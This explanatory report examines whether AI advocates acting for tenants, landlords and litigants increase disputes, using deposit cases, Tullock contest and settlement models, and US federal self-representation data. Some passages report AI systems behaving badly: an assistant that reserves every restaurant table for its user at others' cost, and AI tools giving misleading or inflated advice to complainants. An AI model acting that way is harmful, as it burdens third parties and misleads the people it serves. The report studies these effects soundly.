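# Do Loyal AI Advocates Intensify Human Disputes?

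## What would it mean for loyal AI advocates to amplify a dispute?

An AI advocate is an AI system that argues one side of a disagreement for the person, firm or government that uses it. It may draft a complaint, collect evidence, answer the other side's letters or advise on whether to take an offer. Lawyers, lobbyists and diplomats have long done this work, and the cost of hiring them has kept many disputes short and stopped others from starting. As that cost falls towards zero, some people who study the subject expect more disputes, fought harder, while others expect earlier settlements because AI also makes it easier to predict a result and find a deal.

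A dispute over the deposit on a rented flat is small enough to show the mechanism. Landlords in England and Wales must lodge a tenant's deposit with an approved scheme, which offers free adjudication if the two sides cannot agree. The average deposit is £1,175, according to Tenancy Deposit Scheme figures published by the NRLA, a landlords' association. At another scheme, the Deposit Protection Service (DPS), fewer than 5% of deposits end in a dispute, according to the DPS's *Cleaning main cause of tenancy deposit deductions for a fifth year running*. Suppose a landlord wants to keep £300 for a dirty oven and a stained carpet, and the tenant thinks £100 would be fair. Without AI, the tenant writes a page and attaches some photographs, the landlord sends back the check-out report, and they settle at about £200 or let an adjudicator decide. In the Tenancy Deposit Scheme's early-resolution service,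 42% of disputes settled without adjudication, according to Property118's *Tenancy Deposit Scheme claims it is helping landlords and tenants* (2026).

Now each of them gets a tireless AI agent with access to their email. The tenant's agent reads two years of messages, finds three about a broken extractor fan, blames the fan for the grease and argues that the carpet was old. The landlord's agent answers every point and attaches invoices. The tenant's agent replies within the minute. A week later the adjudicator receives eighty pages about a gap of £200. The tenant and the landlord still want what they wanted before, and neither cares more about the money.

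Some of this already happens. *AI meets inventory reports*, a Property Industry Eye article by an executive at a firm that sells inventory services, describes tenants' long, confident, AI-written challenges to deposit deductions and warns property managers against rebutting every point. Adjudicators decide on evidence, so the extra argument may not help the tenant, but the warning suggests that managers feel pressure to answer it anyway.

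### Terms and measures

Amplification means more disputes, more effort per dispute or slower resolution, while the parties' underlying interests stay the same. A loyal AI advocate is an AI system that faithfully pursues its principal's side of a dispute. The principal is the person, firm, group or state the AI acts for. A party's underlying interest is what it wants from the dispute, apart from how hard it fights. For example, the tenant wants £200 of the disputed £300 back. Effort is the amount of advocacy a side produces. The forum is the court, tribunal, agency or other body that decides the dispute or receives the advocacy.

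Effort differs from spending, which is effort multiplied by its unit cost. Say a page of argument costs the tenant £10 worth of time to write by hand and 10p with AI. A tenant who goes from two pages to forty now spends £4 instead of £20, and the adjudicator has twenty times as much to read. Anyone who looked only at the parties' bills would record an improvement. Amplification therefore needs several measures:

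- The number of disputes, meaning how many complaints, claims and appeals people start. Only about 0.1% of tenants in England challenge a rent increase, writes Loosemore (2026), in *Why the Government’s flagship rent policy won’t survive contact with AI*, using an estimate from the AI model Claude.
- Effort per dispute, in pages, messages, exhibits or hours.
- Time to resolution, from the first complaint to a decision or a deal. The deposit scheme mydeposits resolved the disputes in its custodial scheme in 15 days on average in July 2025, according to Property Reporter's *Nine in ten tenants reclaim deposits, mydeposits data shows*.
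- Cost imposed on the forum and on third parties, including everyone else who waits in the queue. TechRadar's *‘Everyone's got a free lawyer'* describes British caseworkers who face more complaints, and longer ones, with no extra budget.

The number of requests and the complexity of each one can rise separately. In *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services*, Schmitz, Hammond and Chan (2026) collected 84 surges in demand on public services that officials or other credible sources attribute to AI. They found a rise in number in 60% of cases, a rise in complexity in 90%, and both in half. Those shares probably overstate the role of length, since an official notices a strange 200-page letter more readily than a few hundred extra short forms. The distinction also matters for remedies, because a cap on how many claims one person may file does nothing about a claim that runs to thousands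 of pages.

The same terms apply to disputes outside the law. When firms lobby over a regulation, the forum is the agency that reads their submissions. Two states in a border dispute may have no forum, in which case the harm from amplification falls on the states and their neighbours.

### Disloyal AI and bad advice

An AI system can also make a dispute worse by failing its principal. Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, study situations in which several principals each delegate their decisions to an agent. They call it a control problem when an agent fails to act on its principal's preferences, either because it has other objectives or because it is incompetent, and a cooperation problem when the agents do what their principals want but the joint result is still bad.

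They prove that the cooperation problem can remain even when each principal has perfect control over its agent. In a game with two players and two choices, each agent can share its principal's preferences exactly and respond to the other agent as well as possible, but the only stable outcome can still leave the principals arbitrarily far below the best result open to them. A deposit dispute can take this form. Suppose each side can send a short letter or a long brief, and the advantage of a long brief over a short letter outweighs the extra work of producing it. Each side then does better with the long brief whatever the other does, so even a perfectly obedient agent would send one. When both sides do, neither gains an advantage and both have done the extra work.

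Real cases are harder to classify. In *AI generating 'exorbitant' claims for tenants*, Edmunds reports a property manager's account of a dispute with a tenant in New Zealand. The tenant claimed $40,000, mostly over unsafe drinking water. The file ran to 215 pages, including a 101-page report that the manager believed AI had written. After two hearings, the tribunal awarded her $80 for a dryer that had taken four weeks to repair. This looks like amplification, given the length of the file and the number of hearings. But if an AI led the tenant to expect $40,000 from a case worth $80, it served her badly, and a better one might have told her to claim only the $80. Edmunds also reports that an insurance ombudsman called a Google AI summary misleading for suggesting that 80 or 90% of complaints can succeed if people persist. Bad advice of this kind causes part of the present burden, and better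 models could remove that part.

Loosemore's rent example is a cleaner test because the advice to fight is correct. A tenant in England pays £47 to challenge a rent increase and does not pay the higher rent until the tribunal rules, which takes more than four months on average. On a typical rent of £1,500 a month, a 4% increase is £60, so a four-month delay saves the tenant £240, about five times the fee, even if the tenant loses. A competent and loyal advocate would recommend filing almost every time and would have no reason to hurry. Loosemore estimates that each ruling costs taxpayers about £1,000. Most tenants still do not file because the process is a nuisance, so the example is a forecast of what will happen once AI makes filing easy. It does show that an AI can amplify disputes without making a mistake or disobeying.

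### Valid claims that people used to drop

Nuisance and expense also deter people who are in the right. Loc (2026) reports in *Tenant advocacy group calls for penalties on deposit claims* that the campaign group Generation Rent estimates 296,000 households a year lose hundreds of pounds to landlords who retain deposits. Nobody knows how many of them would win if they fought, but hiring a lawyer to recover a few hundred pounds makes little sense. Thomson Reuters describes Depositron, a tool that drafts deposit demands for American tenants in cases that legal services often lack the money or staff to take on.

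A London tenant named David used AI to challenge a proposed rent increase of £17.92 a month, about $24. He looked up comparable flats, then had AI draft the paperwork and compile his evidence. A tribunal rejected the increase, decided that he had already been overpaying and cut his rent by about $279 a month, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Tenant Uses AI to Beat Down His Landlord in Court*.

David wanted a fair rent before he had access to AI. His case added to the number of disputes and took up a tribunal's time, as a hopeless case would have, but it also got him something the law already promised him. A rise in the number of disputes is therefore ambiguous, since some of it comes from people obtaining justice they could not get before. *Rising Caseloads in Judicial Review* (Guy and Tomlinson, 2026) makes this point about administrative justice in Britain, where a growing caseload can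 be a sign of better access and still strain the institutions that handle it.

Disputes can also increase for reasons other than AI. Complaints to Britain's Property Ombudsman in the first half of 2026 were more than 50% higher than in the same period of 2024. Loc (2026), in *Property complaints surge 50% as AI reshapes disputes*, attributes the rise to AI, greater awareness of rights and housing reform, so some of those people would have complained even without chatbots.

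A single case can mix the two. The New Zealand tenant's dryer had really broken down. *Your Landlord Has a Solicitor. You Have ChatGPT. We Need to Talk* (Bouzekrai, 2026) describes a client who came to a university housing clinic in England with nine legal grounds that had visibly been shaped by AI. The problems behind them were real, but some of the advice was wrong.

Success rates can help distinguish amplification from better access to justice. If newly filed claims succeed about as often as the old ones did, much of the increase in filings is probably access to justice. If filings rise and the success rate drops, amplification becomes the likelier explanation. This test is rough, because strong claims often settle before a hearing and disappear from the record, and good claims can fail when someone presents them badly. Effort per dispute is somewhat easier to interpret, at least where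 similar claims end in similar awards after ten times as many pages.

### The argument for escalation and the reply

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) give the general argument for expecting amplification. They start by observing that most parties' goals are neither identical nor completely opposed. They define conflict as any outcome in such a situation for which there was an alternative that would have left at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Their definition covers lawsuits, wars and overfishing. It also covers a deposit dispute that ends at £200 after eighty pages, since both sides could have agreed on £200 at the start and avoided the work of arguing.

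They argue that the selfish incentives that produce conflict also give each party a reason to adopt AI, to gain an advantage over its rivals. Delegating to AI is not guaranteed to increase cooperation, and in some circumstances it could increase the speed and scale of conflict. AI also removes practical barriers that used to keep selfish behaviour in check. Their example is an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town so that its user can choose later and cancel the rest. Every such assistant is loyal to its user, but the restaurants bear the cost. They therefore do not expect aligning each agent with its own user to prevent conflict between users whose interests diverge.

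Hammond and colleagues argue carefully about what could happen, but they do not measure any private disputes. The nearest experiment they cite is GovSim, a 2024 benchmark by Piatti and colleagues, in which 15 language models managed shared resources such as a fishing lake. Even the most advanced models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of cases. A tribunal's time is also a shared resource, so the result is suggestive, but the models are now old and, unlike the lake, a tribunal has rules of procedure.

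Hammond and colleagues also say that AI could help resolve conflicts by searching a wider range of possible settlements, monitoring whether the parties keep their agreements, or mediating between them. They doubt that this would end all conflict, noting that adults can stop children from fighting and still fight among themselves.

The opposing claim starts from the same fall in price. If a forecast of the ruling, a round of bargaining and a mediator all cost next to nothing, two parties who would end up at £200 anyway can agree on it in an afternoon. Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote the Hammond report, has proposed letting AI agents do such bargaining on people's behalf. Research by the Legal Ombudsman, which handles complaints about lawyers in England and Wales, offers some early support. Rose (2026), in *LeO*, reports that AI was more likely to discourage unhappy clients from complaining than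 to encourage them.

Both sides of the debate agree that advocacy is getting cheaper, but they disagree about how people respond. A longer brief might provoke a longer answer, or it might show both parties sooner how the case is likely to end, and models of contests and models of settlement support different answers. Another question is whether a principal who hears that the case is weak will give up, and whether hearing it helps at all where a weak case is still worth filing, as with rent. It also matters whether both parties have the same tools. In England's property tribunals, the AI problems that had come to light by January 2026 came largely from landlords responding to claims, not from the leaseholders who brought them, according to Nearly Legal's *AI issues in the First Tier Tribunal (Property Chamber) and Upper Tribunal* (2026). Who pays for the forum's time matters too. As long as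 the tenant pays £47 for a ruling that costs the public £1,000, both parties can act sensibly and still leave the public with most of the bill.

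## Does cheaper advocacy lead to more fighting in theory?

Economists usually model a dispute in one of two ways. In a contest model, the parties have already decided to fight and choose how much effort to put in. In a settlement model, they know what a fight would cost and choose whether to fight or settle. When advocacy gets cheaper, contest models predict more effort and settlement models predict fewer settlements. Both results hold even when everyone acts sensibly, so they apply to AI advocates that do their job well.

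### How hard each side fights

A contest is a situation in which each side's chance of winning depends on its effort relative to the other's. Neither side gets its effort back, whether it wins or loses. Konrad, in *Strategy and Dynamics in Contests*, finds this feature in litigation, political competition and war. Textbooks such as *An Introduction to Contests* call the rule that turns effort into a chance of winning a "contest success function". The best-known rule comes from the economist Gordon Tullock and gives each side a chance equal to its share of the total effort. If a tenant sends 30 pages and a landlord sends 10, the tenant has a three-in-four chance of winning. No adjudicator works like that, but the rule keeps the calculations simple and captures the idea that one more argument counts for less when many have already been made.

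Suppose the prize is worth V to each side and a unit of effort costs c. A side that puts in x against the other's y can expect to gain:

V × x / (x + y) − c × x

One more unit of effort adds V × y / (x + y)² to the expected prize, so a side gains by adding effort until that amount falls to the unit cost c. Two sides with the same unit cost choose the same effort, so x equals y and the condition becomes V / (4x) = c. Each side therefore produces V / (4c) units of effort and spends V / 4.

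Each side's spending does not depend on the unit cost, c. If c falls to a tenth of its original value, each side produces ten times as much and spends the same amount. When both sides produce ten times as many pages, an extra page shifts the odds by only a tenth as much, so its value falls by the same proportion as its cost.

In this example, a homeowner claims £100,000 from a builder in a case that could go either way. A page of argument costs £100 to produce without AI and £10 with it. The expected gains below are what each side wins or keeps on average, minus what it spends on its own advocacy.

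| | Homeowner's pages | Builder's pages | Spending by each side | Homeowner's chance | Homeowner's expected gain | Builder's expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither uses AI | 250 | 250 | £25,000 | 50% | £25,000 | £25,000 |
| Only the homeowner uses AI | 826 | 83 | £8,264 | 91% | £82,645 | £826 |
| Both use AI | 2,500 | 2,500 | £25,000 | 50% | £25,000 | £25,000 |

When only the homeowner has AI, the two sides still spend equal amounts, but the homeowner gets ten pages for the price of one and so produces ten elevenths of all the pages. Both sides spend less because the contest is lopsided. The builder has little hope of winning and cuts back from 250 pages to 83, while the homeowner can stay ahead without spending much.

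The table also shows why both sides adopt AI. If the builder has no AI, the homeowner gains £57,645 by getting it. If the builder already has it, the homeowner expects £826 without it and £25,000 with it. The builder faces the same choice, so both adopt and end up with the same odds and bills as before. The court receives 5,000 pages instead of 500, but neither side counts the court's reading time when deciding whether to adopt. If the software costs anything, or someone has to supervise it, both sides are slightly worse off than before.

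### How much the extra pages count

A more general version of Tullock's rule raises each side's effort to a power r, which measures how decisive effort is. The homeowner's chance is then x^r / (x^r + y^r), and in an even contest each side spends rV / 4. With r at one half, the homeowner and the builder spend £12,500 each, and a tenfold cost advantage lifts the homeowner's chance to 76%, compared with 91% when r is one. With r at zero, the court ignores volume, and neither side has a reason to write more than the minimum. As r rises towards 2, their combined spending approaches the full £100,000.

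Decisiveness changes the starting level of effort, but not the factor by which it grows. With r at one half, the parties write 125 pages each before AI and 1,250 each afterwards, which is still a tenfold increase. A court that gives only modest weight to volume will therefore get shorter files than one that is easily swayed by it, but its files will grow by the same factor. To slow the growth, the court would have to give volume less weight as the files got longer, for example by skimming.

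The table assumes that every page costs the same. If the obvious arguments come first and each further one takes more work, effort responds less to a fall in price. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) assumes costs of this kind. In its model, effort rises with the square root of the ratio of prize to cost, so a tenfold fall in cost roughly triples effort.

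Spending can also rise. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) covers settings where many contestants compete for a limited number of awards and luck adds to or subtracts from each one's effort. In one of its examples, each contestant's spending rises tenfold when the cost of effort falls to a tenth. An extra unit of effort in that example is worth the same however much effort others make, whereas under Tullock's rule it is worth less as total effort grows. A competition for grants seems closer to this setting than a lawsuit does. Still, the finding that spending stays the same holds under Tullock's rule and its close relatives, not in every contest.

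American spending data don't yet show which of these versions is right. According to *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (2026), households' consumption of legal services, adjusted for prices, was 12.1% above its pre-2020 trend in 2025, so people have not responded to AI by buying less from lawyers. But consumption was already 8.7% above trend in 2021, before generative AI spread, and legal services include wills and house purchases as well as disputes.

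### Weak cases and strong ones

Katz's *Judicial Decisionmaking and Litigation Expenditure* models a lawsuit in which the merits matter as well as spending. Each side pays for research, and each additional dollar yields fewer new arguments. The judge starts with a score for the merits, which can favor either side, adds the plaintiff's arguments, and compares the total with the defendant's arguments. Luck also affects the decision. The model reduces to Tullock's rule when the merits are even, luck follows a common bell-shaped distribution, and going from 10 pages of research to 100 adds as many arguments as going from 1 page to 10.

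In Katz's model, the parties' effort depends only on the ratio of the stakes to the cost of advocacy. A tenfold fall in the price of advocacy therefore has the same effect as a tenfold rise in the stakes. At that price, two people with AI agents would argue over £200 of a deposit as thoroughly as they once argued over £2,000, which is amplification in the strict sense.

Katz also finds that parties fight harder over close cases, since an extra argument is more likely to change the outcome. Suppose the homeowner would win 90% of the time if both sides made equal efforts. Under the same assumptions as in the table, each side then spends £9,000 instead of £25,000. If only the builder gets AI, the builder's chance of winning rises from 10% to about 53%, and each side spends nearly £25,000 because the case is now close. If the homeowner gets AI too, the homeowner's chance returns to 90% and each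 side's spending to £9,000, but each side produces ten times as many pages as it would without AI.

So it matters who gets the tools first. Katz shows that, near the point where neither side wants to change its effort, extra effort by the underdog provokes the favourite to do more, while extra effort by the favourite discourages the underdog. Lawyers often assert that all spending provokes the opponent to spend more, but this is true only of the underdog's. If only the insurer has AI, claimants might give up earlier, which would look like less conflict but might simply mean less justice. If the insurer already has AI and the claimant then gets it, the fight becomes closer and both sides put in more effort. Critics of unequal access to lawyers should welcome that change, but it also produces the most effort.

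### When the parties prefer a deal

All of this assumes the parties fight to the end, and most don't. Shavell (1981), in *Suit and Settlement vs. Trial*, gives the standard account of when they settle. Suppose the homeowner thinks the chance of winning £100,000 is 60%, the builder thinks it is 40%, and a trial would cost each of them £15,000. The homeowner expects £60,000 from the court, less £15,000 in costs, so will accept anything above £45,000. The builder expects to lose £40,000 plus £15,000 in costs, so will pay anything up to £55,000. The settlement range, the deals both sides prefer to a trial, runs from £45,000 to £55,000.

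If a trial costs only £5,000 each, the homeowner won't take less than £55,000 and the builder won't pay more than £45,000. There is no settlement range, and they go to court. In general, the parties can settle when

(plaintiff's estimate − defendant's estimate) × award ≤ the two sides' trial costs added together

Here the disagreement is worth £20,000, so the settlement range disappears once trial costs fall below £10,000 each. The two sides are as stubborn and optimistic as they were before, but a trial used to cost them more than £20,000 in total, so both could gain by settling despite their disagreement.

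*AI and the law* (Thompson, 2024) applies this reasoning to generative AI. As AI makes trial lawyers more productive, the least a plaintiff will accept rises and the most a defendant will pay falls, so more disputes reach court. Thompson finds changes in the same direction when the loser pays both sides' costs.

It is hard to predict how many more disputes would reach court. In *Law's Cost Disease*, Abramowicz simulated many cases in which each party estimates the strength of the case from an imperfect signal. The parties go to trial if their estimates differ by more than their combined costs. At the baseline settings, they litigated 6.2% of cases. Halving the cost multiplied that share by 2.3, to about 14%. The extra cases outweighed the saving per case, so total spending on litigation rose by about 15%. With other settings for the noise in the signals and the share of defendants who are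 actually liable, the multiplier ranged from 1.0, which halves total spending, to 3.4, which raises it by 70%.

Abramowicz does not claim to know which settings match real courts, and thinks finding out would be extremely difficult because nobody can observe disputes that never become lawsuits. The simulation also treats unfiled claims and settled claims as the same. The 2.3 figure is best read as showing that a large response is possible.

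### Do the two models fit together?

Shavell, Thompson and Abramowicz all take the cost of a trial as given and consider what happens when it falls. In the Tullock contest, it stays the same. The homeowner and the builder each spend £25,000 whether a page costs £100 or £10, so settling still saves them £50,000 in total. If the homeowner estimates the homeowner's chance of winning at 60% and the builder estimates it at 40%, they could settle for anything from about £35,000 to £65,000, both before and after AI.

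The two predictions therefore partly conflict. If parties spend what AI saves them on longer briefs, fights get bigger but settling stays as attractive as before. If they keep the savings, each fight stays modest but more disputes go to a decision. A dispute could show some of both effects, but adding the full contest effect to the full settlement effect would count the same savings twice.

The savings from settling depend on timing, because a settlement can't recover money already spent. Katz notes that many cases settle only after the parties have paid for much of the preparation. If an AI agent produces its 2,500 pages in the first week, settling after that avoids little further cost. Parties who still disagree at that point may as well go to trial, though they may disagree less after reading each other's case.

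In the settlement model, two parties who share the same estimate will settle at any positive cost of trial, because the left side of the condition is zero. If the homeowner and the builder both put the homeowner's chance of winning at 50%, they have a settlement range even if a trial costs only £1 each. Cheap advocacy prevents deals only when the parties disagree about the likely result, and AI might reduce that disagreement as well as the cost. Gans (2024), in *Demand for Artificial Intelligence in Settlement Negotiations*, models an AI forecast that removes the disagreement altogether.

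The rule that shared estimates lead to a deal has an exception when negotiating costs money. Shavell assumes it is free. A side that must pay to prepare for talks has already spent that money when they begin, and can't count on recovering it in the bargain. *Costly Pretrial Agreements* argues that fully rational parties may end up at trial for this reason. In such cases, cheaper AI help with negotiation would make settlement more likely, even if nobody's forecast changed.

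### Disputes that were not worth starting

In Shavell's model, a plaintiff who pays only their own costs will sue if the expected award is at least as large as those costs. His example is a $10,000 claim that would cost $1,000 to take to trial. A plaintiff with a 75% chance of winning sues, while one with a 5% chance expects only $500 and does not sue. If the cost falls to $100, the break-even chance drops from 10% to 1%, so the claim with a 5% chance becomes worth bringing.

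The same fall in cost also makes it worthwhile to file a $500 claim that is almost certain to succeed. The theory doesn't determine how many of the new claims will be strong. *The New Pro Se* (2026) raises the possibility that merit will matter less in the decision to file as complaints get cheaper.

The cost of starting a claim, such as finding the right form, learning the procedure and taking a day off work, may keep more people out than the price per page. In an even Tullock contest, a claimant gains V / 4 on average before starting costs, whatever the price per page, because both sides produce fewer pages when each one costs more. So if starting costs £500, only claims above £2,000 are worth bringing. If AI cuts that cost to £50, the threshold falls to £200, which is the size of the gap in the deposit dispute. The nuisance that deters most tenants in Loosemore's rent example is a barrier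 of this kind.

Defendants make a similar decision. *Legal Expenditure as a Rent-Seeking Game* (Farmer and Pecorino, 1999) treats both the choice to sue and the choice to defend as decisions to enter a contest. Someone who owes money and would probably lose may now pay up or ignore the claim because a defence costs too much. With a cheap advocate, that person might contest a claim that would otherwise go unopposed.

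Cheaper defence can also prevent disputes. Thompson considers a claimant who has no case and files only in the hope of a settlement. If defending the claim costs £3,000 and filing it costs £50, the defendant would rather settle for an amount in between than fight, so the claimant files. If AI cuts the cost of defending to £40, the defendant would fight the claim, and the claimant, who expects to lose at trial, doesn't file. Whether such claims become more common depends on whether the cost of filing or the cost of defending falls faster. These claims end in a settlement or a withdrawal, so a court that counted only its trials would miss the change.

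When a contest is open to more than two parties, cheaper entry raises total spending even under Tullock's rule, by drawing in more contestants. *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) gives a formula under which N equal contestants with constant costs together spend a share (N − 1) / N of the prize, so two contestants spend half of it and ten spend nine tenths. With a £100,000 prize, lowering the entry cost from £10,000 to £1,000 increases the number of contestants there is room for from three to ten. This model fits a planning decision that many neighbours and firms can try to influence better than it fits a lawsuit.

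Whether the extra disputes are bad depends on effects that plaintiffs ignore. Shavell (1982), in *The Social Versus the Private Incentive to Bring Suit*, points out that a plaintiff considers their own legal costs but not the defendant's, which tends to produce too many suits. But a plaintiff also ignores the good that a suit may do for other people, for instance by making builders more careful. Cheaper advocacy could move the number of suits closer to the right level or further from it, depending on whether the ignored costs or the ignored benefits are larger.

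### Better contracts and better decisions

AI can also prevent disputes. In Thompson's example, Quincy wants to buy a used van. A lawyer could write a contract that covers a dead battery, a missed payment and many other problems, but each extra clause costs money, so Quincy stops at some point and leaves gaps for a court to fill. AI makes clauses cheaper, which should mean fewer gaps and fewer disputes. An AI-drafted tenancy agreement might have stated who had to fix the extractor fan, which would have settled one of the main issues in the deposit dispute in advance.

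However, cheap litigation gives people less reason to write careful contracts. If a court case over the van would cost little, Quincy may as well leave the gaps and argue later. Thompson expects the drafting effect to be larger in commercial property and large infrastructure projects, where almost any gap could be expensive, and the litigation effect to be larger in commodity trading and mass consumer goods. Thompson also predicts more litigation over accidents between strangers, because they involve no contract. These forecasts assume for simplicity that AI cuts the costs of drafting and litigating by similar amounts. A tool that was much better at one than the other could reverse them.

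More litigation may improve the law. Thompson draws on an older theory that people challenge wasteful legal rules more often than sensible ones because they lose more under wasteful rules, so the wasteful rules gradually disappear. On this view, a rise in accident cases would improve accident law sooner. That benefit depends on courts having time to decide the cases properly, and a flood of filings would leave them less time for each.

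Extra effort might also make individual decisions more accurate. Abramowicz argues that high litigation costs make the merits matter less, and gives the example of a lawsuit over $1 that would cost $1 million in legal fees. It would certainly settle, but the terms would have little to do with who was right. When litigation is cheap, a defendant with a good case has less reason to pay to settle a bad claim.

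Katz's model gives this hope limited support. In the example of the strong claim, the homeowner wins 90% of the time whether each side writes 90 pages or 900, because the extra arguments cancel out. More effort improves accuracy only if it uncovers facts that the court would otherwise have missed. The tenant's agent did that when it found the three messages about the fan, and the first search through two years of email may well be worthwhile. A fortieth page of argument about those messages is less likely to improve accuracy.

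### Procedure that assumes high costs

In these models, the rules of the forum are fixed, but many real rules depend on what advocacy costs. Abramowicz collects examples from American law. Federal judges can limit discovery, the stage at which each side demands documents from the other, when it would be too expensive for the needs of the case. They can also exclude needlessly repetitive evidence. And they weigh the expense of a hearing when they decide how extensive it must be before the government can take away someone's benefit.

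Abramowicz calls such rules automatic stabilizers, by analogy with government spending that adjusts itself to the economy. As costs fall, a judge who applies the same rule should allow more documents, more evidence and longer hearings. For example, an objection that a request would take a lawyer three weeks has little force if an AI can answer it in an hour. Abramowicz mostly welcomes this, since the public gets more justice when it is cheaper. But it also means that some existing limits on the parties' effort will loosen just when they can do more.

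Judges can respond in ways that limit litigation. Abramowicz suggests that if AI speeds up paperwork more than hearings, judges may decide more cases on written submissions and hold fewer trials. He also cites the legal scholar Yonathan Arbel's argument that judges will tighten procedure, or even the substance of the law, to control the number of cases. Fees and limits on filings could control it more openly.

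Reducing the time legal work takes can change criminal sentences even if the law stays the same. American legislatures have sometimes set sentences higher than they thought necessary, to give prosecutors leverage in plea bargains. Prosecutors offer those bargains partly because they lack the time to try every case. If AI gives them the time, they can insist on harsher plea terms, and defendants may serve longer sentences than the legislators intended.

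### Which predictions hold up

The safest prediction is that when advocacy gets cheaper for both sides, each produces more of it in the disputes they do fight. This holds whether effort affects the outcome a lot or only a little, whether extra pages cost the same as earlier ones or more, and in Katz's model of a court that weighs the merits. It fails only where extra effort can't influence the result or a rule caps effort. It is nearly as safe to predict that cheaper advocacy will bring out claims that only cost had held back, though a cheap defence will deter some others.

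Predictions about money are much weaker. Total spending can fall, stay the same or rise, depending on the shape of the costs and who has AI. The settlement rate depends on how far the parties disagree and whether they keep what AI saves them or spend it on more argument. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026), a paper on using AI output to fill gaps in contracts, defers analysis of AI's combined effect on which disputes people litigate.

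The models also cannot predict delay, because none of them includes time. They can explain why a tribunal would receive ten times as many pages, but how long the parties then wait depends on how many people the tribunal employs and how fast they read.

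## Have AI tools brought more disputes to courts and tribunals?

The most detailed evidence comes from US federal courts, which record every civil case and who had a lawyer. For about twenty years, roughly one civil case in nine involved someone representing themselves. By 2025, it was one in six. Even sceptics accept that the increase happened, but they disagree about how much of it AI caused and whether the new cases are weaker than the old ones.

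### The increase in cases without lawyers

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million US federal civil cases going back to October 2004. They left out prisoners' cases and mass litigation, such as thousands of claims over one product. They matched the cases to 46 million docket entries, which are a court's records of each event in a case. They also ran an AI-text detector on 1,600 complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, choosing 200 at random from each year from 2019 to 2026.

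| Fiscal year | Self-represented cases | Share of civil cases | Sampled complaints with AI text (calendar year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2005–2022 average | 23,210 | about 11% | 0.1% (2019–2022) |
| 2023 | 27,370 | 11.4% | 1.0% |
| 2024 | 31,478 | 14.5% | 3.5% |
| 2025 | 41,490 | 16.8% | 10.5% |

In early 2026 the detector found AI text in 36 of 200 complaints, or 18%. With a sample this small, the true figure could plausibly be from 13% to 24%. The sample mixes complaints by lawyers with complaints by self-represented people, and it probably contains too many by lawyers, because lawyers, journalists and researchers supply most of the documents in the public archive it comes from.

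The increase came almost entirely from plaintiffs without lawyers. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer averaged 19,705 a year between 2015 and 2022 and reached 39,167 in 2025. Cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. We would expect this pattern if filing became easier, because plaintiffs choose whether to start a case and defendants do not. Farmer and Pecorino's model also allows for defendants who fight claims they would once have ignored, but there is no sign of them in these federal court figures.

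Some of the new plaintiffs might have hired a lawyer a few years ago and now use AI instead. Their cases would not add to the number of disputes. *The New Pro Se*, which covers 2.8 million federal filings, gives a rough idea of how many plaintiffs could have switched. After ChatGPT's release in November 2022, self-represented plaintiffs filed an average of about 2,270 more cases a quarter than before, while represented filings fell by about 1,020. Even if that whole drop came from plaintiffs switching to self-representation, more than half of the increase would be additional cases. More plaintiffs could have switched if lawyers replaced the clients they lost with new ones, a possibility that Shah and Levy also raise.

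They use a simple model to predict which kinds of case should grow. A person hires a lawyer if the lawyer is worth more to them than the price, counting the better result and the effort saved. AI makes people better at doing the work themselves, which reduces what the lawyer is worth to them. Say a lawyer charges $5,000 and is worth $5,500 to someone with a discrimination claim and $50,000 to someone with a patent claim. If AI takes $1,000 off both values, only the first person goes to court alone. Growth should therefore appear in the kinds of case where many people already represented themselves.

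To test this, Shah and Levy split 86 types of case into two halves by how often people represented themselves before AI tools were available. The half they call simple includes civil rights (51% self-represented), foreclosure (31%) and employment discrimination (18%), while the complex half includes patents (3%) and product liability (4%). The self-represented share rose sharply in the simple half and barely changed in the complex half. They class 63% of the simple cases, and none of the complex ones, as standardized complaints that suit a fill-in court form. That contrast is somewhat overstated, because the courts also publish forms for Social Security reviews and wage claims, which are in the complex half.

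This test is weaker than it looks, because anything that made self-representation 50% more common in every category would add 15 points to a category that started at 30% and only 2 points to one that started at 4%. But the increase does not seem to have been proportional. *The New Pro Se* reports that the self-represented share rose from 28.2% to 35.6% in civil rights cases and from 11.2% to 19.5% in a broad group of other claims under federal statutes, while it barely changed in intellectual property cases and fell in Social Security and immigration cases.

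The increase was also too widespread for a new policy at one courthouse to explain. In all but six states, self-represented people filed more cases in 2025 than in any single year from 2005 to 2022.

Vermont had by far the largest increase, and it gives an idea of how AI helps people file. Self-represented people used to bring about 45 federal cases a year there, but in 2024 they brought 1,121. In nearly all the new cases, they asked a judge to make the immigration service decide a delayed application, such as one for a green card. Applicants had shared instructions online for suing in Vermont, where the small court moves quickly. A popular Reddit guide from December 2024, whose author admitted to knowing nothing about law, recommended having Microsoft Copilot draft the claim and paying a freelance lawyer $150 to check it.

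These people had real grievances, since some had waited two years or more. They already wanted a decision before AI existed, and AI made it easier to ask a court for one. But they needed more than help with drafting. They also needed to know whom to sue, which they learned from the guide, and where to sue, which they learned from other applicants. Leaving Vermont out lowers the national self-represented share for 2024 by only about half a percentage point.

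### More activity in each case

By the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more docket entries per court in their first 180 days than before AI. Most of that growth came from an increase in the number of cases. Entries per case rose 38%, from 16.9 to 23.3, which implies the average court had about 87% more of these cases (1.87 × 1.38 ≈ 2.58). The figures cover 54 of the 94 federal districts, and those 54 handle about 80% of the cases.

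Entries per self-represented case again changed most in the simple types of case, where they rose by 48%, while they stayed at about 19 in the complex types. Entries also rose in cases where everyone had a lawyer, from 18.2 to 22.5 per case. Shah and Levy describe this as both sides generating more activity, and they warn of an arms race. But they compare two groups of cases, not two opponents in the same case, so the figures don't show whether one party's filings provoke the other's.

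The 38% increase is far smaller than the tenfold growth in the simplest contest model. But a docket entry can be a 200-page motion, a one-paragraph request for more time or an order from the judge, so the count wouldn't change if a plaintiff filed the same number of documents but made each one five times as long. The increase per case also became clear only in 2025, so there are very few quarters to judge it by.

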